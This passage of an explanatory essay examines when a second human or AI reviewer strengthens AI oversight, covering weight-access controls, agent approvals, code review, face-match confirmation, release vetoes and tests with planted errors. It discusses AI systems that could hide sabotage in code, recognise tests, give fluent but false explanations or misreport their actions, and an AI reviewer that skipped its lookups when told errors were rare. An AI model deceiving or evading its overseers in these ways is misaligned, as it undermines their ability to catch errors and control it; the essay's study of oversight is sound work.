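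Science has often survived shared errors like this. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research on very capable systems can't rely on correcting errors this way, because releasing a dangerous system might do catastrophic harm before anybody found the mistake.

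They offer an argument, not an experiment, and some parts of it are stronger than others. The claim about training for approval has some experimental support and follows almost directly from how the training works. The claim about inhuman mistakes is less secure, since such mistakes could also help reviewers, as some are easy to notice because they are strange. The argument is also much weaker for tasks with clear criteria for success, where a test can catch an error that no reviewer would.

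### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many people think reviewers need less expertise than this suggests, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less skill than solving one. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, is the best-known defender of this idea as a basis for supervising AI systems. He hopes people can delegate alignment research to AI systems because they will be able to evaluate the results.

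Leike separates a strong and a weak version of the claim. In the strong version, people can tell every good alignment proposal from a bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good proposals would matter less, because the AI system can always produce more. Leike thinks the strong version is probably false, although it may hold for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. In the weak version, people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them, and he is fairly optimistic about that.

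To judge the danger that an AI system will convince reviewers with unsound proposals, it may help to ask what would happen if a company gave the work to clever people who didn't care whether it was right. They could easily fool someone who had an hour, but if the evaluation were long and included well-informed critics, they might find it easier to do the work properly. This may be a better guide than a counting argument, on which only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would convince a given reviewer are also sound, because soundness is a demanding extra condition, so a system that searches for convincing proposals will mostly find unsound ones. The same argument would apply to human authors, and it would imply that nearly everything persuasive that people write about alignment is worthless, which seems too strong.

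In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that people routinely buy thinking they couldn't do themselves. Nobody, including Apple's chief executive, could design an iPhone alone. johnswentworth replied that such successes usually have another explanation: the buyer could have done each part of the work, the product is standardized, or it only has to impress people who know no better.

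A commenter called DirectedEvolution emphasized instead that some things are very hard to make but easy to judge once they exist. Anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back, and a conventional trial could show that a new vaccine worked. Louis XV of France had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but in his day there was no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. The two largely agreed in the end that alignment is more like the king's problem, because nobody yet has a reliable test for it.

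Both sides can therefore be right about different tasks. Checking is probably easier than doing for most work, especially if the result can be tested. But judging a new cryptographic method may be ten times easier than inventing it and still be far too hard for two web developers. An organization that wants two people to vouch for an output needs both of them, or at least one with a veto, to be able to see what is wrong with it. A signature on a safety assessment is meant to keep out bad assessments, so it also requires something close to Leike's strong version, which he doesn't expect to hold.

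### Judges who had already done the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found an unusual way to get qualified judges. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their research questions, and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who had supplied the questions then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

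The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One objected that the data and experiments were hard to justify. The other objected that the agent had tried a few approaches without success and concluded that none could work. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

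Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test, because conferences receive so many papers that reviewers often lack expertise in the ones they get. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Agreement between two such reviewers may therefore be weak evidence of a paper's quality.

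The result gives some support to Leike's view, because the judges reached a clear verdict in far less time than the research would take. But they could evaluate the work because they had already spent months on the same question, and few organizations will have two such people for every output.

Finding some of the flaws may not have required such judges. Kirgis and colleagues also had AI tools review the drafts, and these raised many of the same criticisms. But the tools listed the serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, mostly adding caveats when they should have started again. Two reviewers without the right background could easily do the same as the tools and list a fatal flaw among minor corrections.

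The study covered only two research questions, and the judges knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both papers were also plainly bad, so the study did not test whether experts reading a paper that looked good would catch a flaw that an AI system's training had made hard to see.

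## Which parts of AI oversight resemble authorization

Much of AI oversight doesn't need judges as well prepared as the researchers who graded those two papers. An organization can require a second approval before an employee opens a model's files, an AI agent spends money, anyone acts on a camera system's match between a face and a photograph, or a company releases a product. How much the second approval helps depends on how closely the task resembles authorization.

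*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for overseeing AI systems. It points out that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. Requiring two approvals gives each approver control, because either can refuse, but it doesn't give them understanding. The five tests from earlier (a standard fixed beforehand, approval that settles the matter, deviations that a trained person can see in time, competence that somebody can certify, and a fear of what one person might deliberately do) mostly show how much understanding a task needs. Few real tasks pass or fail all five, so it helps to separate the parts of a task that resemble a missile launch from the parts that resemble a tax calculation.

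### Access to model weights and changes to permissions

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company tightened access to the weights when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access must:

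1. prove who they are with a physical security key;
2. give a reason;
3. get a second person to authorize the request when they make it;
4. finish within a limited time, after which the permission expires automatically.

Requiring a second person's approval and a security key for access to model weights is about as close as AI oversight gets to a launch control center. The second person decides whether the employee may have access, and the key verifies who is asking. Anthropic says this control makes it less likely that a thief who takes over one employee's account will reach the weights. A thief with a stolen password would also need the physical key and a colleague's cooperation.

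Approving an employee's access request is a weaker check than the launch crew's in two ways. First, the approver has no equivalent of the crew's sealed packet to check the written reason against. She can compare "I need to debug a failing server" only with what she knows about the employee's work, and if she knows little, she will probably accept anything plausible. Second, her part ends when she approves the request, whereas two people in a no-lone zone have to stay together for the whole task. The time limit on access partly makes up for this.

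Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. It defines them as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes the people who use the two-party system every day. Anthropic had widened this exclusion earlier the same month, according to its web page on the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A second approver still makes theft harder for a dishonest researcher, who now has to lie convincingly to a colleague, but Anthropic did not claim to be protected against such theft.

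Once AI systems can replace a company's research staff, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every developer in the industry be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do catastrophic harm with its models. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

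Some of the protection works even if the approver is careless. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which are very large. If they took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, for example, copying them out would take about 23 days, leaving plenty of time for an alarm. The limit has the same purpose as the 12 feet between the launch keys. In 2025, Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to reach limits this tight only over time.

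Reviewing changes to permissions is a similar task. Permissions determine who can read which files or which servers can connect to the internet, and a company can make changes to them easy or hard to check. Under a plan Anthropic published in October 2024, staff would have to write all new production infrastructure as code before it went live, and the security team would review any changes. A reviewer can then compare a few lines of code with the request. If the request is for one person to read one folder for a day, but the change lets a whole team edit it permanently, anyone trained to read such files will see the difference. Requiring written requests in advance in effect gives the reviewer a reference standard.

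Comparing each change with its request doesn't reveal whether several individually harmless permissions combine to allow unauthorized access. One employee may have permission to run programs on a server, and the server may have permission to read the weights, each for a good reason. Two reviewers making this comparison would approve both, even though together they could let the employee read the weights. Finding the combination requires understanding the whole system, which goes beyond matching a change to its request.

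Companies that host Anthropic's models for customers must maintain equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and approval of access to model deployments. Amazon's approval teams apply the same idea to other sensitive operations. In all these arrangements, the main question is whether a particular person may do a particular thing now, and a second person helps a lot in answering it.

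### Approving what an AI agent does

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by operating a web browser. Many agents ask for permission before doing something the user can't undo. Suppose an agent asks to buy two museum tickets for $40. The user's permission is as definite as a treasurer's approval of a payment, and the agent can't pay without it. But the tickets may be for the wrong day or for a day when the museum is closed, and the request may not show either problem.

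*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigates how well people can see what an agent has done. Its three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, used Magentic-UI, an experimental browsing agent from Microsoft. Magentic-UI shows the user its plan, each action it takes and screenshots of the web pages it visits, and it asks for approval before irreversible steps.

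In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe task wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium task wrong in ten of twelve.

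The aquarium errors came from choices the agent made along the way. In six attempts, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers were fairly lenient, since they accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had said otherwise.

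In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged finished tasks whose right answers the researchers knew. They used three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Share of wrong answers recognized | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 525 seconds |

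Each kind of summary came with its own tasks, and some tasks may have been harder, so the ranking is uncertain. The reasons people gave are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, although a sensible route can still include one wrong price. The flowchart, which showed the agent's route most clearly, seems to have encouraged this reasoning.

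For the third study, the researchers built a new display from the best parts of the others. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one.

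A calculation from the published averages also shows that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display improved accuracy only because people accepted two right answers that had been rejected with the ordinary display. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had prepared the new display from the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark next to that requirement.

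These are small studies with wide margins of error, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant. The participants also worked alone and judged finished tasks. But someone approving an agent's next action relies on the same kind of record, usually with less time. If two people each accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and their misses were independent, both would accept about 21% of them. Since participants so often gave the same reason for accepting a wrong answer, the real figure would probably be higher.

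One finding supports the people who favor approvals. Some participants changed their minds about what they wanted, or decided that a result was good enough. One was happy with five recipes after noticing that the agent had found only five of six. The user's judgment is enough for a personal errand like this, because nobody else is entitled to say how many tuna recipes they need. The savings on aquarium passes, however, depend on the aquarium's prices, whatever the user thinks of the result. An agent's request often contains both kinds of question, and a second person is little use for questions of preference.

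Frequent requests create a further problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper argues that a good approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, and that today's interfaces don't support this. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, but its description of the approver's job seems right, and that job is very different from comparing two codes.

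A company could still sensibly require two people to approve an agent's largest payments. A second person would stop an employee who had told the agent to pay his own account, and might stop a payment that an attacker had slipped into the agent's instructions, if the request shows the recipient and the amount. Neither approver could tell from that request whether the agent had picked the right supplier.

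### Merging code after a second person's review

Programmers *merge* a change when they add it to the shared version of a program. Many companies require someone other than the author to approve the change first.

One purpose of code review is to stop anyone from changing a program alone, which also helps control access to the weights. A person who could quietly alter the software that handles the weights wouldn't need anyone's permission to read them. This is presumably why Anthropic put mandatory code review in the same item of its 2024 plan as multi-party authorization. For the code that holds its weights and security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, names a team responsible for each critical part, and requires a cryptographic signature on every change so that a computer can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it since.

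SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, also includes a two-party review requirement, under which two trusted people must agree to a change so that no one person can alter the software. Anthropic uses the framework to verify signatures when it turns source code into running programs, and it planned to require a record of origin for every software package. These checks also answer a definite question, which is whether the program on the server came from the code that people approved.

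The reviewer also has to judge whether the code is good, which a cryptographic signature can't show. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. Relying on plans and tests saves time and often works, but two reviewers who both do it may approve code that neither has really read.

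Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck changes that the author has edited slightly since people approved them. The second use fits authorization well because an approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so someone has to confirm that the new version differs only in the way the author claims. Using an AI system to look for defects in code that a similar system wrote is less reassuring, because coding agents from different companies have made the same mistake about circles.

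Code review has recently become a safeguard against the AI systems that write code. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic lists code review among the ways to deny AI models opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, counts reviews of code changes among the measures that can block an action inside the company. This partly resembles a launch control center, where one officer may act in bad faith and the other doesn't share his aim. But an officer who reaches for the wrong switch is easy to see, whereas a capable system trying to hide a weakness in thousands of lines of code would put it where reviewers are least likely to look. A reviewer's different aims therefore help only if she can also recognize what the system has done.

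### Two people to confirm a face match

The European Union's AI Act already contains a two-person rule for the output of an AI system. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Nobody may act or decide based on such an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

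The rule has important limits:

- It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the areas in which a false match could do the most harm.
- It doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.
- The person operating the system can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system's own logs to record their separate checks.
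- It doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

As two-person rules go, this one is well written. The law requires both reviewers to be competent, and the word "separately" excludes the kind of joint check that the Sydney nurses carried out. As in a missile launch, nothing happens until both people confirm, in this case that the match is correct. The reviewers also have an existing photograph in the database to compare.

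Two photographs don't match in the way that two codes do. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained volunteers each looked at 12 pairs of faces and said how sure they were that both pictures showed the same person. Nine of the pairs showed different people, chosen because one of four commercial face recognition programs would have accepted them as matches at some setting.

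Such a program gives each pair of faces a score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the program stricter. The researchers sorted the false matches into three groups by how strict a setting each would survive:

- false matches that a program makes at a rate of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people;
- false matches at a rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000;
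- false matches at a rate of between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict group and 21% in the strictest. The rate was higher in the strictest group because a stricter program rejects pairs that look only somewhat alike, so the remaining false matches are people who look very much alike. Training an AI system on human approval has a similar effect.

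Strict settings are still much better overall, although reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that get through. Suppose a program compares a million pairs of different people, and reviewers make errors at the volunteers' rates. At a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000 comparisons, the program reports 1,000 false matches, and a reviewer accepts roughly 90. At a threshold of one in 100,000, it reports ten, and the reviewer accepts two or three. An organization that counts on its reviewers to catch 90% of false matches will therefore overestimate them in its strictest and probably most serious uses.

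If two reviewers each accepted 21% of the false matches independently, 4.4% would get past both. But some lookalikes fool far more people than others. If half of the pairs fooled 2% of people and the other half fooled 40%, the average would still be 21%, but 8% would get past both reviewers. Even then, the second reviewer would stop more than half of the first one's errors. A second reviewer helps more here than with an AI system's research report, probably because nearly everyone has some skill with faces.

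Two reviewers would also reject many true matches, though this error is less serious for a rule meant to prevent action against the wrong person. The volunteers accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, so two of them working separately might both confirm as few as 45%. Trained staff with ordinary pictures would probably do better, because the researchers had picked the true matches that the programs scored lowest and counted "not sure" as a rejection.

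The four programs were about equally accurate, but volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. So the value of a second person depends partly on which program the organization buys, and the organization can't judge that value from the program's accuracy alone.

The study differs from the situation the law covers. The volunteers were untrained, and facial examiners would probably catch more. The pictures were high-quality, unlike those from many street cameras. The task was closer to checking a claimed identity than to searching a database, although Edakoth and colleagues expect the same decline there. Most importantly, nobody told the volunteers what the program had decided. Under Article 14(5), two people may work separately but both know that the system reported a match, which could lead both to see a likeness.

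### The decision to release a model

Before a company releases a new AI model, somebody has to approve it. At Anthropic, the list of people involved has grown. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the October 2024 procedure, in which staff wrote a report arguing that a new model was far enough from certain dangerous capabilities and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the result as a set of veto points for large advances in capability, held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members.

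None of the changes Anthropic describes for the next three versions, up to May 2026, removes these vetoes. One change gave the Trust more power, including the right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the outside reviewers. thezvi is skeptical that any of this binds the company much, since Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes.

Vetoes like these are valuable for the same reason as the attorney general's certificate in the nuclear proposals. They stop a chief executive who is worried about a competitor from releasing a model alone. The Trust helps most here, because a second executive with the same bonus and the same worries about competitors might also want the release. Approval from all four would show that the company had followed its own procedure and that nobody entitled to object had done so.

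Their approval also settles a question that is partly about values. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. A company's leaders decide how much risk it will take, although outsiders who bear that risk may reasonably disagree with them. But the size of the risk is a question of fact, and four approvals don't reduce it.

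The approvers learn about that fact mostly from the company's own risk assessment, which has no fixed standard to meet. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out had become harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Many of the conclusions in its August 2026 report are also graded judgments. For example, the company considers its models "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly, and considers widespread, undetected severe misalignment (aims the developers did not intend) "very unlikely".

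Anthropic supports this last conclusion with four others. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", given its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. The other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely", given what the company knows about how training can go wrong. The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four, which makes sense if they are reasonably independent evidence. If they all depend on tests that the models can recognize as tests, they are much weaker evidence together. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Neither one board member nor two can settle the question by reading the report carefully.

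People who sign in sequence, like the four groups at Minot, may also assume that someone earlier checked the difficult parts. The chief executive may rely on the scientists, the board on the chief executive, and the Trust on all of them. Outside review could help. For the most capable models, Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside expert with no stake in the outcome to review its risk reports. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch gaps in the reasoning but is hardly disinterested.

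Refusing permission is much easier than judging the risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model needed stricter protections, but it applied them because it couldn't rule out the need. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company didn't have to prove that any particular model was dangerous. People with the power to refuse can do so when they are merely unsure, so having several of them is an advantage.

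### Research results, safety arguments and honesty

Some tasks are so unlike authorization that a second signature adds almost nothing unless the signer understands the subject. Reviewing research results is one example, for the reasons given in the example of the two web developers and the cryptographer. Judging safety arguments or a model's honesty is difficult in other ways.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of dangerous models make "a strong argument" that the models will not cause a catastrophe. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections would be enough. This keeps the policy flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Two people reviewing a safety argument therefore have only the argument, its evidence, and their own opinions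 of what makes an argument strong.

Anthropic expects that AI systems could eventually do much of the research on which risk assessments rest, and could be good at deceiving people and manipulating evidence. It recommends that analysts then consider carefully whether much of the key evidence is suspect. A second reviewer who reads the same evidence has the same problem. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make arguments about risk and which arguments are adequate. That would prevent a company from approving its own argument because it wants to sell the product, but the third parties would still need to know what a good argument looks like.

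Part of judging whether a model is honest resembles matching codes, because models describe their own actions and people can often check those descriptions. In the study of the browsing agent, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A second person whose only job was to compare the log with the cart would probably have caught the error.

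Reviewers have nothing similar to look at when a model explains why it did something. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning an agent presents may not be what drove its actions. The explanation can be fluent, consistent and false, so two reviewers both finding it convincing does not show that it is true. An accurate explanation may also omit the detail that matters.

Reviewers tend to concentrate on the parts they can check by matching, as the nurses at the British children's hospital did. In the third study of the browsing agent, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot agreed with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. So two people reviewing a safety argument may both confirm that its figures agree with its tables, and sign it believing they have reviewed it thoroughly.

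The table compares the tasks, starting with those closest to authorization. The order is approximate and might change depending on how an organization arranges its work.

| Task | What reviewers compare | What a second person guards against | What stays unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a model's weights | The requester's identity and stated reason with their job | A stolen account, or one employee acting alone | A believable false reason, and what the employee does once inside |
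| Changing a permission | The changed lines with the written request | One person widening access, by mistake or on purpose | Harmless permissions that together open a way in |
| Approving an agent's action | The proposed act with the user's instructions | A payment or deletion that nobody asked for | Assumptions the agent made on the way, and later consequences |
| Merging code | The signed change with the approved version, and the code with its tests | One author altering the program alone, and ordinary slips | Subtle defects, and sabotage that neither reviewer can recognize |
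| Confirming a face match | Two photographs | One reviewer's carelessness or bad faith, and many false matches | Lookalikes who fool most people |
| Releasing a model | The decision with company policy, and the risk report with its thresholds | One executive forcing a release | Errors in the assessment that all the approvers rely on |
| Judging a research result | The text with its data and sources, and the reviewers' own knowledge | Slips, and figures that don't agree | Flaws that neither reviewer has the knowledge to see |
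| Judging a safety argument | The argument with its evidence | One person's wish to approve it, and visible gaps | Shared assumptions, and evidence that an AI system has manipulated |
| Judging a model's honesty | The model's reports with separate records of its actions | Mismatches that one reviewer overlooked | Convincing accounts of its reasons, which have no record to match |

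## Ways to make a second review count

Two officers in a launch control center provide a much stronger check than one because examiners have tested both, each reads the code independently, and both have a sealed packet to compare it with. A company that reviews an AI system's research reports starts with almost none of these conditions, but it can create some of them.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

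When there is no written procedure to examine reviewers on, a company can test them with planted errors, as researchers tested the nurses with wrong vials and doses. The company takes outputs that specialists have already examined closely, puts mistakes into some of them, and asks its reviewers to read them all at their usual speed. It leaves some outputs unaltered to see whether reviewers also reject good work, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

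A short test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. To show with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than one error in 20, she would have to catch 59 in a row, because a reviewer who misses exactly one in 20 would do that less than 5% of the time.

The reviewers should read the same outputs separately, because the company needs to know which errors they both miss. Suppose a test contains 40 errors. Ann catches 28. Bob also catches 28, but he misses 10 of the 12 that Ann missed, so together they catch 30. Carol catches only 22, but these include nine of Ann's misses, so she and Ann together catch 37, which makes her a better partner for Ann than Bob is, despite her lower score.

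A company that hasn't planted errors might try to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more. If most of the second catch is marked, they conclude that few fish in the lake have escaped both nets.

This works badly for the reviewers in the earlier example of plain and obscure defects. Each catches 475 of 1,000 defects, and about 406 of these are the same. The fish calculation puts the total at 475 × 475 / 406, or about 555. The two have found 544 between them, which would leave only about a dozen, but 456 remain. The estimate is too low because the reviewers tend to miss the same defects, which makes their catches overlap more, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

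Planting useful errors takes some skill. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set was so easy that the systems found nearly all of it. Litvak needed several more attempts, and found that good errors required deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. A company's first test would probably also be too easy and make its reviewers look better than they are.

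Planted errors may also differ from the ones reviewers will meet in practice. Litvak doesn't know how closely the 100 resemble errors in real papers, or which types are most common there. Whoever plants the errors also has to know what a serious mistake in the subject looks like, so nobody can write the test for a subject that nobody yet understands. The two web developers from the earlier example could not have tested each other on encryption code, because neither would have thought to plant the reused number.

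### AI systems as second reviewers

AI systems are now a cheap source of further reviews. Litvak gave the altered papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools, 11 setups in all. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst found 30, and the 11 together found 93.

The gain came from combining different systems. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each on the same papers, and the repeated runs found no additional errors. Running the same model again is therefore a bit like hiring a second reviewer with the same knowledge and habits. Litvak notes that the result might have been different with other settings for how much a model's answers vary.

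Even the different systems missed some of the same errors. If each had missed errors at its own rate and independently of the others, an error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting past all 11. Seven of the 100 errors did, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they reported only the results that looked good. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. A checklist question about it might well have helped, as it did for the nurses whose checklist told them to verify the patient's identity.

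Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so somebody would have had to read roughly 44 comments per paper besides those that identified planted errors. Some of these may have been about real faults in the original papers, and others may have been nonsense. Telling them apart takes much of the expertise that the company hoped the AI reviewer would supply.

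The exact scores also matter less than the pattern, because an AI model matched comments to errors, people only spot-checked the matches, and newer models have since appeared. But Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and found a similar best score of 71.6%.

### When an assistant repeats the error

A company might give its human reviewer an AI assistant and count the two as a pair. This helps only if the person catches errors the AI makes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often that happens. They collected 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model had lied, and recruited 416 people online. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

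Unaided humans answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The humans were right on 12.7% of all the questions when Sonnet was wrong, and Sonnet was right on 15.5% when the humans were wrong. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their mistakes were independent. Still, human errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than two AI models' errors did with each other (0.60), so on these tasks a person gives a more independent second review than another AI model does.

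Then the researchers gave people help from an AI model. In one method, the model suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, it split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Help that people received | Human answers right when the model was wrong, without help | With help | Change when the model was right |
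|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller tasks, partly filled in | 36.2% | 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller tasks. But the reviewers became much worse at correcting the model, which is the main reason for having them. An organization that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless. With the suggested answers, the share of questions that both the humans and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%.

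On two of the eight question sets, when the assistant's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. On another set, the method meant to leave the uncertain parts to the person had already filled in 96% of them. These results suggest that people were mostly reading the model's work, which made it harder for them to think of a different answer.

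Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole drop. The participants were also online workers, not experts. Still, both methods had the same effect, and that effect fits the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found.

The unassisted judgments are also hard to use. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between the human's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each of 260 combinations, the score averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever of the two was better alone. A company that reviews outputs can more easily stop and investigate whenever the person and the AI system disagree. But in this study, that would have meant investigating more than a quarter of the questions to raise accuracy from 65% to at most 78%.

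The order of the work may matter more than the choice of assistant. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgment before showing them any advice. They also cite an experiment in which people relied on an assistant more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict. Both methods require people to form their own opinion.

### An AI reviewer that did not look

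An AI reviewer can also fail without making any mistake about what it reads. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time in the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and nine lookups covered a whole brief. It was told that a lookup took three minutes and that an error that reached the client would waste ten hours.

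In the main comparison, Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs, such as one from another quarter or one with two digits swapped. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, 30%, it looked things up for every brief and let no errors through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs and let nine of the 12 errors through.

Lijo then added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but seven errors got through. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then looked nothing up.

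Across all these conditions, whenever the reviewer looked at a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A test with planted errors that required it to check everything would therefore have given it a perfect score. Companies should measure how much a reviewer looks at as well as how much it can catch. Software can do this automatically by logging each lookup. Companies should also be cautious about telling any second reviewer how reliable the first one is. A person who hears that a system is nearly always right is, in a sense, doing a primed check, even if nobody has told him what to expect in the output.

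Together with Litvak's results, this suggests that an AI reviewer probably adds an independent check if it comes from a different developer than the system that produced the output, works from the original sources, and has to record what it checked. Another copy of the same model, or a reviewer that reads only the producer's summary, will probably repeat the producer's error. A reviewer that knows the producer's reputation may not check the output at all.

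### Splitting a judgment into comparisons

Some questions that seem to call for judgment consist mostly of smaller questions that someone can look up. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a US court can issue a *default judgment*, a ruling for the creditor without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each.

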